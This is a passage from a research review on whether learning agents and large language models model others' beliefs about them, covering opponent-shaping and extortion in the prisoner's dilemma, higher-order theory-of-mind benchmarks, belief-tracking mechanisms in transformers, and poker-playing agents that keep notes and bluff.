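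On average, agents with some form of memory earned about 60% more than the agent without memory, and the oracle earned 127% more. The best tailored agent earned 42% more than the LSTM on average and beat it in 11 of the 12 versions of the game. The LSTM therefore learned much less about who knew what than would have been useful.

Its mistakes suggest the difficulty began with its own knowledge. It stepped onto its base without all the pieces 41% more often than the oracle did. When it had something new to tell its listeners, it was also 64% more likely than the oracle to say something they all already knew.

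But the gap between the LSTM and the oracle reflects more than theory of mind. Sclar and colleagues also wrote a simple script in which the agents gather in the centre, take turns saying what they know and go to their bases when they have everything. In versions with more pieces of information than agents, this script earned 92% more than the oracle on average, so the oracle was not an upper limit. Even agents that were given everyone's knowledge often failed to learn a good strategy. The LSTM's poor results may therefore be due as much to the difficulty of learning the game as to any inability to represent what others know.

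SymmToM also includes a test of second-order theory of mind. A blue agent sets out to talk to an agent in the bottom left corner. The red agent has nothing to gain from the agent in the corner, but should go there to meet the blue one. To plan this from the start, the red agent must predict whom the blue agent will want to talk to, given what the blue agent thinks the others know. The best trained agent moved perfectly in 75% of the trials, compared with 33% for the best untrained one.

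There are good reasons to doubt that this result shows second-order theory of mind. The agent that scored 75% was one of the tailored ones, whose table records what others know but not what they think others know. The blue agent was also moving throughout the test, and Sclar and colleagues suspect that the red agent used its movements as feedback. The red agent could do well just by following it, without knowing why the blue agent was going to the corner. The learned agents also generally failed the lower-order tests, in which the other agents stood still.

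## Has any general learner come to model how others see it?

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that probed a recurrent agent trained on reward for a representation of its partner's beliefs about it. In related recent work, Sane and colleagues built observers' beliefs about the agent into their algorithm, and Wang and Wang asked a network about the beliefs of story characters, who have no beliefs about the network. The closest evidence from general learners is indirect and comes from a network that predicts moves in rock-paper-scissors and from agents that learn to benefit from how their opponents adapt to them.

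### Levels of reasoning in an onlooker

The rock-paper-scissors data came from 100 people who played the game in a brain scanner. They thought they were playing another person, but their opponent was a bot that reasoned at level 0, 1 or 2. It kept to one level for each block of 40 rounds, apart from occasional random moves. *LSTM model predicting outcome of strategic thinking task exhibits representations of level-k* (Stepanik, 2023) trained an LSTM with 50 units on records of these games. The network took eight rounds at a time as input and predicted the bot's next move. It predicted 92% of the bot's non-random moves correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. A version that predicted the human's next move reached 59%.

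A level-0 bot chooses each move with a fixed probability. A level-1 bot estimates from recent rounds how often the human plays each move and plays the best response, much like the zero-order agents of de Weerd and colleagues. A level-2 bot assumes the human responds to it in the same way, so it works out the best response to its own recent moves and plays whatever beats that.

To find out whether the LSTM represented these levels, Stepanik trained a separate small classifier for each round of a block to read the bot's level from the network's 50 activations. At the start of a block the classifiers did no better than chance, but within a few rounds they were right in over 99% of test cases. Stepanik also joined the first half of one block to the second half of another, in which the bot played at a different level. After a short period of uncertainty, the classifiers identified the new level.

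The network probably did not represent thoughts about thoughts. Each level is a rule that links the bot's next move to earlier moves. The level-2 rule uses only the bot's own past moves, so apart from its random choices, a level-2 bot would play the same way whatever the human did. The network could therefore predict the bot without taking the human into account. Stepanik also raises the possibility that the network learned several separate strategies with no order among them, and a game with three moves is probably too simple to show whether it did.

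There is also no comparison with a classifier that takes the moves directly as input, which might do equally well because the moves reveal the level. Stepanik's Bayesian model infers the level from the moves alone. It differs from the LSTM mainly in that it comes to assign one level such a high probability that its estimate barely shifts when the level changes.

The network was not playing, so the levels do not describe anyone's view of it. If it had taken the human's place against a level-1 bot, it would have had some reason to track how the bot saw it, since that bot keeps count of its opponent's habits. But the bot's view would be an expectation about the network's moves, like Bob's estimate in matching pennies, and the network could have calculated it by counting its own recent moves.

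### Learning to influence how others learn

Research on opponent shaping has produced agents that do have something to gain from how others see them. It began with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two agents that learn from reward, each treating the other as a fixed part of the world, usually end up defecting. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a learning rule, LOLA, that allows for the other agent's learning. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of Ann's and Bob's policies, and V₁ and V₂ the rewards that they can expect. An ordinary learner in Ann's position changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). With LOLA, she changes it to increase

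V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Δθ₂ is the change Bob will make to his policy if he is an ordinary learner, and η is the size of his learning steps. What Bob learns depends on how Ann plays, so she can choose her policy partly for its effect on his next one. In the experiments, two LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat, while two ordinary learners defected. An agent that went one step further and tried to exploit a LOLA opponent gained nothing extra.

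LOLA has a built-in model of how Bob learns, and the basic version also needs access to his parameters. Foerster and colleagues tested another version that estimates his policy from his behaviour. Like Alice in the 1998 simulation, a LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is simpler than itself, which is false when two LOLA agents play each other.

*Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for a model of Bob's learning. It treated each episode of the original game as one step in a larger game, in which Bob's learning is part of the environment. Model-free reinforcement learning could then find ways to steer him over many episodes. In the prisoner's dilemma, it found extortion, a type of strategy discovered mathematically only in 2012. The researchers also trained these agents with ordinary learners at first and then, gradually, with each other. This schedule,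 based on the cognitive hierarchy, avoids an infinite regress because neither agent has to calculate how the other learns. In the simplest games, however, the agent received both players' policies as input, so it didn't need to infer anything about its opponent.

A single recurrent network can also learn to shape an opponent. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi and colleagues, 2023) trains a network called Shaper against a new opponent in each trial. The opponent updates its policy after every episode. Shaper's weights stay fixed during the trial, but it carries its hidden state from one episode to the next. After the trial, an evolutionary algorithm adjusts the weights to increase Shaper's total reward.

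In matching pennies, where a win earns 1 point and a loss costs 1, Shaper averaged 0.9 points per round against an ordinary learner, while a similar agent without memory averaged 0. The game resembles the one between Ann and Bob, because the learner's policy reflects how Shaper has been playing. But Shaper did not always need to remember how that policy had developed. In two-round episodes, it scored 0.5, while a version that lost its memory between episodes scored 0. In 100-round episodes, both versions scored 0.5, presumably because they had enough time to observe how the opponent was currently playing.

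In another test, the opponent in a prisoner's dilemma stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper had not trained against such opponents, but it changed its play, exploiting those that had settled on cooperation and defecting against those that had settled on defection. A version without memory of earlier episodes did not adapt in this way.

Shaper may have noticed that its opponent was no longer forming a view of it, or it may have followed a simpler rule, which is to keep defecting while the opponent cooperates and to relent when the opponent starts to cooperate less. That rule could produce the same behaviour because an opponent that is still learning will soon cooperate less if Shaper keeps exploiting it, while one that has stopped learning will not. Khan and colleagues tested only behaviour, so their results do not distinguish these explanations.

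### How extortion works

A player who extorts makes her cooperation depend on her opponent's so that he can raise his own score only by raising hers more. In the prisoner's dilemma used by Weis and colleagues, for example, both players get 1 point if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

Suppose Ann cooperates 80% of the time after both players have cooperated, 30% of the time after only she has, 50% of the time after only Bob has, and never after both have defected. Over a long game, her average score will be three times Bob's, whatever he does.

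| Bob cooperates | Ann's average per round | Bob's average per round |
|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 |
| half the time, at random | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| always | 1.29 | 0.43 |

If Bob adapts to increase his own score, he will end up always cooperating, though he will earn less than half of what each player would earn if both always cooperated.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses extortion to explain why agents that allow for each other's learning come to cooperate. When such an agent meets ordinary learners, it finds that extorting them increases its reward. When it meets another agent like itself, each is under pressure to give in to the other by cooperating more. Agents therefore need to train with both kinds of partner to learn to cooperate this way.

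### From varied opponents to cooperation

Weis and colleagues asked whether this could happen without any special method for learning about others' learning. They proposed that an agent that adapts within an episode can serve as the ordinary learner, even though its weights stay fixed until the episode ends.

Each game lasted 100 rounds. A learning agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five randomly set probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they had.

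The researchers tried two training methods, both with a GRU whose hidden state has 128 numbers, the same size as in the cooking experiments. One was A2C, a standard form of model-free reinforcement learning. The other, Predictive Policy Improvement, trains the GRU to predict the next observation, the next reward and the agent's own next move. To choose a move, the agent uses these predictions to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its usual choice towards moves that earn more reward. The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both methods.

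To find out why, Weis and colleagues split the process into steps. They first trained an agent against only the fixed strategies. It learned to identify its opponent's strategy during a game and settle on the best response.

The researchers then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, because an agent that looks for the best response to any strategy will give in to an extortionate one. The extortioner earned about 0.9 points per round when trained with the predictive method and 1.25 with A2C. The A2C agent's play was irregular, and they suspect it had found a complex strategy for exploiting its particular opponent.

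In the third step, two extortioners trained against each other. If both had rigidly followed the rule in the example above, they would soon have defected forever, since neither cooperates after both have defected. But these agents still adapted during the game, and each drew the other towards cooperation. Training then reinforced the change, so later games began more cooperatively. With A2C, the agents moved towards cooperation at first, but in some runs they later went back to defecting.

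Training with the full mixture of opponents combines these steps. The fixed strategies keep rewarding the agents for adapting, which leaves them open to extortion by other learners. Partway through training, agents still tried to extort their opponent at the start of a game, then moved towards cooperation if the opponent was another learner. They mostly defected against fixed strategies that did not reward cooperation as tit for tat does.

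Two further experiments ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against each other and so had little reason to learn to adapt. In the other, they faced the usual mixture of fixed strategies and learners but received a description of their opponent at the start of each game. The description gave a fixed strategy's probabilities of cooperating but identified a learner only as a learner, so the agents no longer had to infer which kind of opponent they were facing.

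### Does this require a model of the other's view?

The case for such a model is strongest in the second step. The frozen agent's hidden state summarises how the extortioner has played so far, and the frozen agent uses this summary to decide whether cooperation is worthwhile. The summary is a view of the extortioner, at least in the weaker sense of an expectation about its behaviour, and the extortioner benefits from keeping that view favourable. If the extortioner could track how close the frozen agent was to giving up on cooperation, it could defect as often as the frozen agent would tolerate, then cooperate before the frozen agent gave up.

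Theory also gives a reason to expect such tracking. In the 2025 theory of Meulemans and colleagues, ideal agents' predictions come to account for what others predict about them. Weis and colleagues describe their own predictive agents as a practical approximation of these ideal agents, but a GRU with 128 numbers is not guaranteed to meet the theory's conditions.

However, Ann's rule in the example extorts any opponent that adapts to increase its own score, even though the rule is only four fixed probabilities based on the last round, with no record of Bob's view of her. All the necessary knowledge of how opponents adapt went into choosing those probabilities. Training could likewise store a successful routine in a network's weights, without the network tracking the opponent's view in its hidden state. This is especially likely in the second step, where the extortioner faces a single frozen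 opponent and can learn its reactions over many games.

The simulations in the predictive method do not show whether the learner models how others see it, either. They estimate how the opponent will respond to each possible move, which Bob in the 1998 simulation also did without attributing thoughts to anyone.

The two experiments that ended in defection show that cooperation depends on agents inferring whom they are facing and adapting, but not that the agents infer how their opponents see them. An agent that knows its opponent's strategy from the start does not need to adapt, so others have no adaptation to exploit. Cooperation would therefore disappear whether or not the agents had been tracking how their opponents saw them.

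### The closest studies against the criteria

The table applies the criteria for a nested belief to these studies and to the two from the previous section in which researchers decoded the most about a partner. The table omits LOLA, which has the opponent's learning rule built in, and Lu and colleagues' agents, which could see their opponent's policy in the simplest games. In the table, "view" means what the partner or opponent believes about the agent.

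| | Mon-Williams and colleagues | Ostrow and colleagues | Stepanik | Khan and colleagues | Weis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What training rewards or corrects | reward | reward | predictions of moves | reward | reward with A2C; predictions with the other method |
| Does anyone form a view of the network? | no | some opponents do | no, it does not play | yes, by learning | yes, the other learners do |
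| Is the view decodable beyond the network's own history? | no view to decode; partner's speed decoded | not tested; type of opponent decoded | no view to decode; bot's level decoded | not tested | not tested |
| Does the record depart from the truth when the other is mistaken? | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| Does changing the record change behaviour? | not tested | only for type of opponent | not tested | not tested | not tested |
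| Does it transfer? | only for speed | only for type of opponent | only for level | behaviour adapts when an opponent stops learning | not tested for views |
| Does the agent act to alter the view? | no | not tested | it cannot act | its behaviour has this effect | its behaviour has this effect |

The studies that decoded something from a network decoded only a partner's speed, type or level. Those in which agents profit from an opponent's view of them did not look for that view in the hidden state. An obvious next step would be to combine the two approaches, but adding a probe to the prisoner's dilemma would not be enough. As in matching pennies, both players have seen the same rounds, so the probe might work out Bob's estimate of Ann from her record of them, even if her network does not represent that estimate.

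The game also gives Bob few chances to be wrong about Ann in a way she could detect. Only her next move is hidden from him, and both players have the same payoffs. His view of her is mostly an expectation about how she will play, which she could model at first order. Ann would be using second-order theory of mind only if Bob also tracked what she expects of him and she represented that. Two learners that adapt to each other might in principle reach this point, but their cooperation alone cannot show that they have.

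## What do large language models add to the answer?

Researchers have rarely tested recurrent agents for second-order theory of mind, but they have often tested large language models for it. Like the recurrent agents, these models have no built-in module for reasoning about other minds. They are general networks trained mainly to predict the next word of a text, so if they can reason about nested beliefs, general learning can produce that ability.

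This would not show that a recurrent network could learn the same thing from reward. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to draw on earlier words instead of relying on a hidden state. Language models also learn from human writing, which is full of words for what people think, want and know. Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) suggest in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* that a command of this language may itself support reasoning about minds. A network that learns matching pennies from its wins and losses is not trained on any such language.

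### Sixth-order statements

Street and colleagues wrote seven short stories about everyday situations, with true-or-false statements about the characters' thoughts and feelings. They labelled the statements second to sixth order, counting the reader's own thought as one order. GPT-4, which they tested in January 2024, judged 89% of the statements correctly, and adults judged 90% correctly. At the sixth order, GPT-4 scored 93% and adults 82%. In an earlier preprint with the same title, Street, Siy and colleagues (2024) concluded that the best models had developed "a generalised capacity for ToM", but the published abstract omits that phrase.

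Street and colleagues had more than 29,000 people each judge a single statement, then used the majority's answer to each statement to calculate the human score, so it is not the average person's score. If 60% of the people who judged each statement had been correct, the human score would have been 100%. GPT-4's lead at the sixth order was based on 14 statements, each presented in four ways, and was not statistically significant. At the fifth order, humans did significantly better than GPT-4, scoring 98% against 82%.

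Two of the other models, PaLM and Flan-PaLM, were the same size and differed only in Flan-PaLM's extra training in following instructions. PaLM scored 59% on the theory-of-mind questions and Flan-PaLM 84%. Street and colleagues suggest that the extra training may bring out a potential for theory of mind in large models. But PaLM also judged only 60% of plain factual statements about the stories correctly, compared with 94% for Flan-PaLM, so the training may mostly have taught Flan-PaLM how to answer true-or-false questions.

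### A perfect score and an outside loop

Hi-ToM, a test that Wu and others introduced in 2023, has questions up to the fourth order, counted as in studies of children. In its stories, characters enter a room, move an object between containers and leave. In some stories they also tell one another where the object is. Each question has 15 possible answers.

*Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% on 400 Hi-ToM questions when asked to reason step by step, and 100% with the paper's method, RecToM. Qwen3.5, a much smaller open model, rose from 90.5% to 100%.

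Suppose Ann and Bob see the ball in the box. Bob leaves, and Ann moves the ball to the drawer. To find out where Ann thinks Bob thinks the ball is, the method turns the story into a list of events and the facts that are true after each one. It then builds Ann's version of the list by removing what she could not observe and assuming that she keeps her earlier beliefs unless she observes a change. Here she misses nothing. Next it builds Bob's version from Ann's. Bob was out of the room when the ball moved, so in his version the ball stays in the box. The question is now "Where is the ball at the end of this list?", and the answer is the box. A fourth-order question takes four rounds of this procedure.

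The language model turns sentences into facts, picks out the names in the question and infers what each character could observe. A program repeats the procedure for each name, passing the list of what that character could observe to the next round. The researchers also supply rules about visibility, such as that people in a room see what happens there and that everyone notices who comes and goes. The program's loop nests one viewpoint inside another, so the model doesn't have to.

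Lei and colleagues tested how much some of the other support contributes. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 still scored 100% when they had to update the facts themselves, following the same written rule. They scored 93% and 93.5% without the lists of facts but with the loop still in place. The perfect score thus shows that current models can carry out each step reliably. Arslan, Hohenberger and Verbrugge proposed that children also work through nested beliefs as a series of simple steps, but a child has to keep track of the series without a program's help.

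The score may also depend on which questions the researchers chose. You et al. ran RecToM on a different selection of Hi-ToM questions and got 67.5% with Gemini 3 Flash, which had scored 98.5% in the original study. They also found a flaw in the test. It contains every question twice, with different instructions, and for 138 of its 600 questions the two copies have different official answers.

Training with rewards can raise Hi-ToM scores without an outside loop. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) trains small language models to write an if-then rule before they answer, such as "If Noor believes the pitcher contains oat milk, then she will use it." A right answer adds 2 points and a wrong one subtracts 2, while the format adds or subtracts half a point. On Hi-ToM, a 14-billion-parameter version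 of Qwen2.5 improved from 45% to 68%, and a 1.5-billion-parameter version improved from 16% to 49%.

This is reinforcement learning, but it rewards correct answers to questions about beliefs. That reward resembles the labels that taught ToMnet more than the reward in matching pennies, where nobody asks Ann what Bob expects. The training questions also came from the same tests as the final ones, so the models could have learned regularities in how those tests are written. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not check whether a model's rule is correct or whether the model uses it.

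### Four believers and one event

A question with four nested beliefs may need much less than fourth-order reasoning. Suppose Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan all watch the ball go into the box and see one another watching. A reader can then ignore three of the names in "Where does Ann think Bob thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the ball is?" and still answer correctly. The one shared event gives the answer at every order, as the public belief does in a card game.

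You and colleagues therefore measure what they call the effective order of a question. They break the question into parts, starting with the first person named and adding one person at a time, and find the latest event that settles each part:

effective order = number of different events in {s₁, s₂, …, sₖ}

Here k is the number of people in the chain, and sⱼ is the event that determines the part of the chain containing the first j people. In the story about Ann and Bob, the move to the drawer determines where Ann thinks the ball is, and the earlier sight of it in the box determines where she thinks Bob thinks it is. This question has two nested beliefs and an effective order of two. If Bob had stayed to watch the move, the effective order would be one.

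Only 3 of Hi-ToM's 120 fourth-order questions have an effective order of four, and their average effective order is 2.07. Models can also use a second shortcut, because the right answer to 85% of these questions is also the object's real location or the answer to a shorter version of the question. The same is true of 67% of second-order questions. This may help explain why, in Lei and colleagues' results, GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored higher at the fourth order (71%) than at the second (60%).

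The same problem affects the test by Street and colleagues. The statements they label sixth-order contain three or four nested states by the count used for children. Their average effective order is 2.00, although You and colleagues relied on a language model to identify the events in this test. Some stories also state the nested thought outright, so a reader only has to find the sentence.

You et al. then wrote 1,000 questions in which each added person requires a different event. The table gives average accuracy over four models: GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The direct answers cover stories in prose and dialogue, and the next three rows cover prose only.

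| Method | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 73.5% | 44.6% | 43.6% | 20.0% | 21.9% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HopTrace | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |
| Direct answer, with the model's extended thinking | not reported | not reported | not reported | 60.5% | 57.9% |

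Across all five orders, RecToM did no better than step-by-step reasoning (54.9% against 55.2%). This may be because the new stories include people who watch in secret, misread what they see or are in the room without paying attention, and a rule such as "whoever is in the room sees it" fails in those cases.

In HopTrace, a method from You and colleagues, the language model only records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. A program then searches these records for the answer. On a subset of 90 questions, the program was right every time when people wrote the records and 73% of the time when a model wrote them. In another test, where the models also had to do the searching, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored close to the full method, while the two weaker models dropped to about 30%. The strongest models can evidently follow a procedure for nested beliefs when given one.

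The results with extended thinking are the best evidence that models can do some of this without an outside procedure. With extended thinking, a model writes down intermediate results and reads them back, and its accuracy of about 60% is far above the 20% for immediate answers at the fourth order. Some of these answers may still come from shortcuts. In the new questions, each added person points to an earlier event, so a model that names an early location will sometimes be right at the fifth order. You and colleagues also concede that a question's effective order does not establish the minimum reasoning it requires.

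### How a model looks up a belief

Correct answers don't show how a network produces them. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced this process step by step in three open models. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither knows what the other is doing. The model is then asked, "What does Carla believe the cup contains?"

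A transformer holds a vector for every word and revises these vectors layer by layer. In the middle layers of Llama-3-70B, the vectors for Bob, the bottle and the beer carry a mark meaning "first", and the vectors for Carla, the cup and the coffee carry a mark meaning "second". The vector for "coffee" also receives copies of the marks for Carla and the cup. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, their marks reach the last position in the text, and attention finds the drink with matching copies. This lookup returns only "the second drink", and another lookup about twenty layers later retrieves the word "coffee".

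To test this account, the researchers replaced the vector at the last position with one from another story, where the characters appeared in the opposite order and the right answer was "tea", the first drink. When the replacement came from layer 56 or later, the model answered "tea". When it came from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories but is the first drink in the original one. The account predicts this if those layers hold "the first drink" and not yet a word. No intervention on a recurrent agent's model of its partner has had such a precise result.

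But this lookup does not require the concept of belief. It would work just as well for "What did Carla put in the cup?", because each character in these stories knows only about their own drink. Another part of the mechanism comes closer to theory of mind. Some stories include a sentence about whether one character can see what the other does. The model gives this sentence its own mark and attends back to the sentence while processing the question. When Prakash and colleagues replaced the vectors for "cannot observe" with those for "can observe", the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink that the character would have seen.

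The questions ask what one character believes about an object, so the mechanism covers only first-order theory of mind. To study higher orders, You and colleagues blocked two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, from using particular paragraphs of a story. When a model had answered correctly, blocking the paragraph that settled the whole question hurt its performance much more than blocking those that settled shorter versions of it. The models thus seem to rely mainly on the deciding event rather than on an answer for each person in turn. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were correct answers to a shorter version of the question.

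A recurrent network could not use this mechanism unchanged, because it does not keep separate vectors for earlier moments. It would have to hold the marks and the facts together in its hidden state. It may also need lookbacks less. Prakash and colleagues suggest that lookbacks are useful because a language model cannot predict what a later question will be, so it leaves information in place until it is needed. An agent that plays one game learns in training which facts affect its reward, and can discard the rest.

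### Poker players with notebooks

Opponents in a game can form an opinion of the model, unlike characters in a story it reads. In each session of *Readable Minds* (Lin and Hou, 2026), three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 play 100 hands of poker against one another. Lin and Hou varied whether the agents could keep a file of notes between hands and whether they received advice on strategy. They ran five sessions for each of the four combinations, 20 in all, which gave about 6,000 records of one agent playing one hand.

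A language model then rated the notes from 0 to 5. Notes with nothing about an opponent score 0, a description such as "aggressive player" scores 2, and a prediction of what the opponent will do in a given situation scores 3. Notes about how an opponent sees the agent score 5. GPT-4o independently rated a sample of 127 files and gave the same score in about 80% of cases.

| Notes | Strategy advice | Average highest level | Hands with a simple bluff | Hands with a bluff based on a view of the opponent |
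|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3.0 | 25.0% | 18.2% |
| yes | no | 2.8 | 16.4% | 11.6% |
| no | yes | 0 | 14.0% | 0% |
| no | no | 0 | 19.8% | 0% |

Lin and Hou conclude that memory is both necessary and sufficient for this behaviour. The zeros are weak evidence for that, because the ratings came from the agents' notes and the researchers had forbidden half of the agents to write any. An agent without notes could not have scored above zero, whatever it worked out about its opponents during play. The zeros for deception may have the same cause. A bluff counts as deception only if the agent made it because it expected that opponent to fold, and Lin and Hou do not explain how they established this for agents that left no notes.

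Lin and Hou also describe the behaviour as unprompted, but the agents without strategy advice had instructions to "track opponents". They also write that individual agents often reached level 5, although the highest level in the table is 3.

Other results do not depend on the ratings. Agents with both notes and strategy advice followed a standard chart of opening moves 67% of the time, compared with 79% for agents with the advice alone, so keeping notes changed how they played. It is less clear that the notes were accurate, because only 55% of 56 descriptions of opponents were right about the direction in which the opponent differed from the others, which is not significantly better than guessing.

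One level-5 note reads, "He knows I'm tight so my bluffs will get through." A tight player bets only on good cards, so the note attributes to the opponent a belief about how the agent plays. This is only first-order theory of mind. The agent also may not have worked it out from the game, because the model's training data probably included a good deal of poker advice in which players reason this way.

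None of these language-model studies therefore tests whether a model understands what others believe about it. Lin and Hou recorded agents' notes on such beliefs but compared them only with how opponents played, not with what those opponents thought. Their data may allow that comparison, because every agent in the sessions with memory could keep notes, and the files are public. A researcher could compare Ann's note about Bob's opinion of her with Bob's own note about Ann. If Ann plays tight and both notes describe her that way, they may match only because each describes her play. Cases where Bob is wrong about Ann and her notes show that she has noticed would be more informative.
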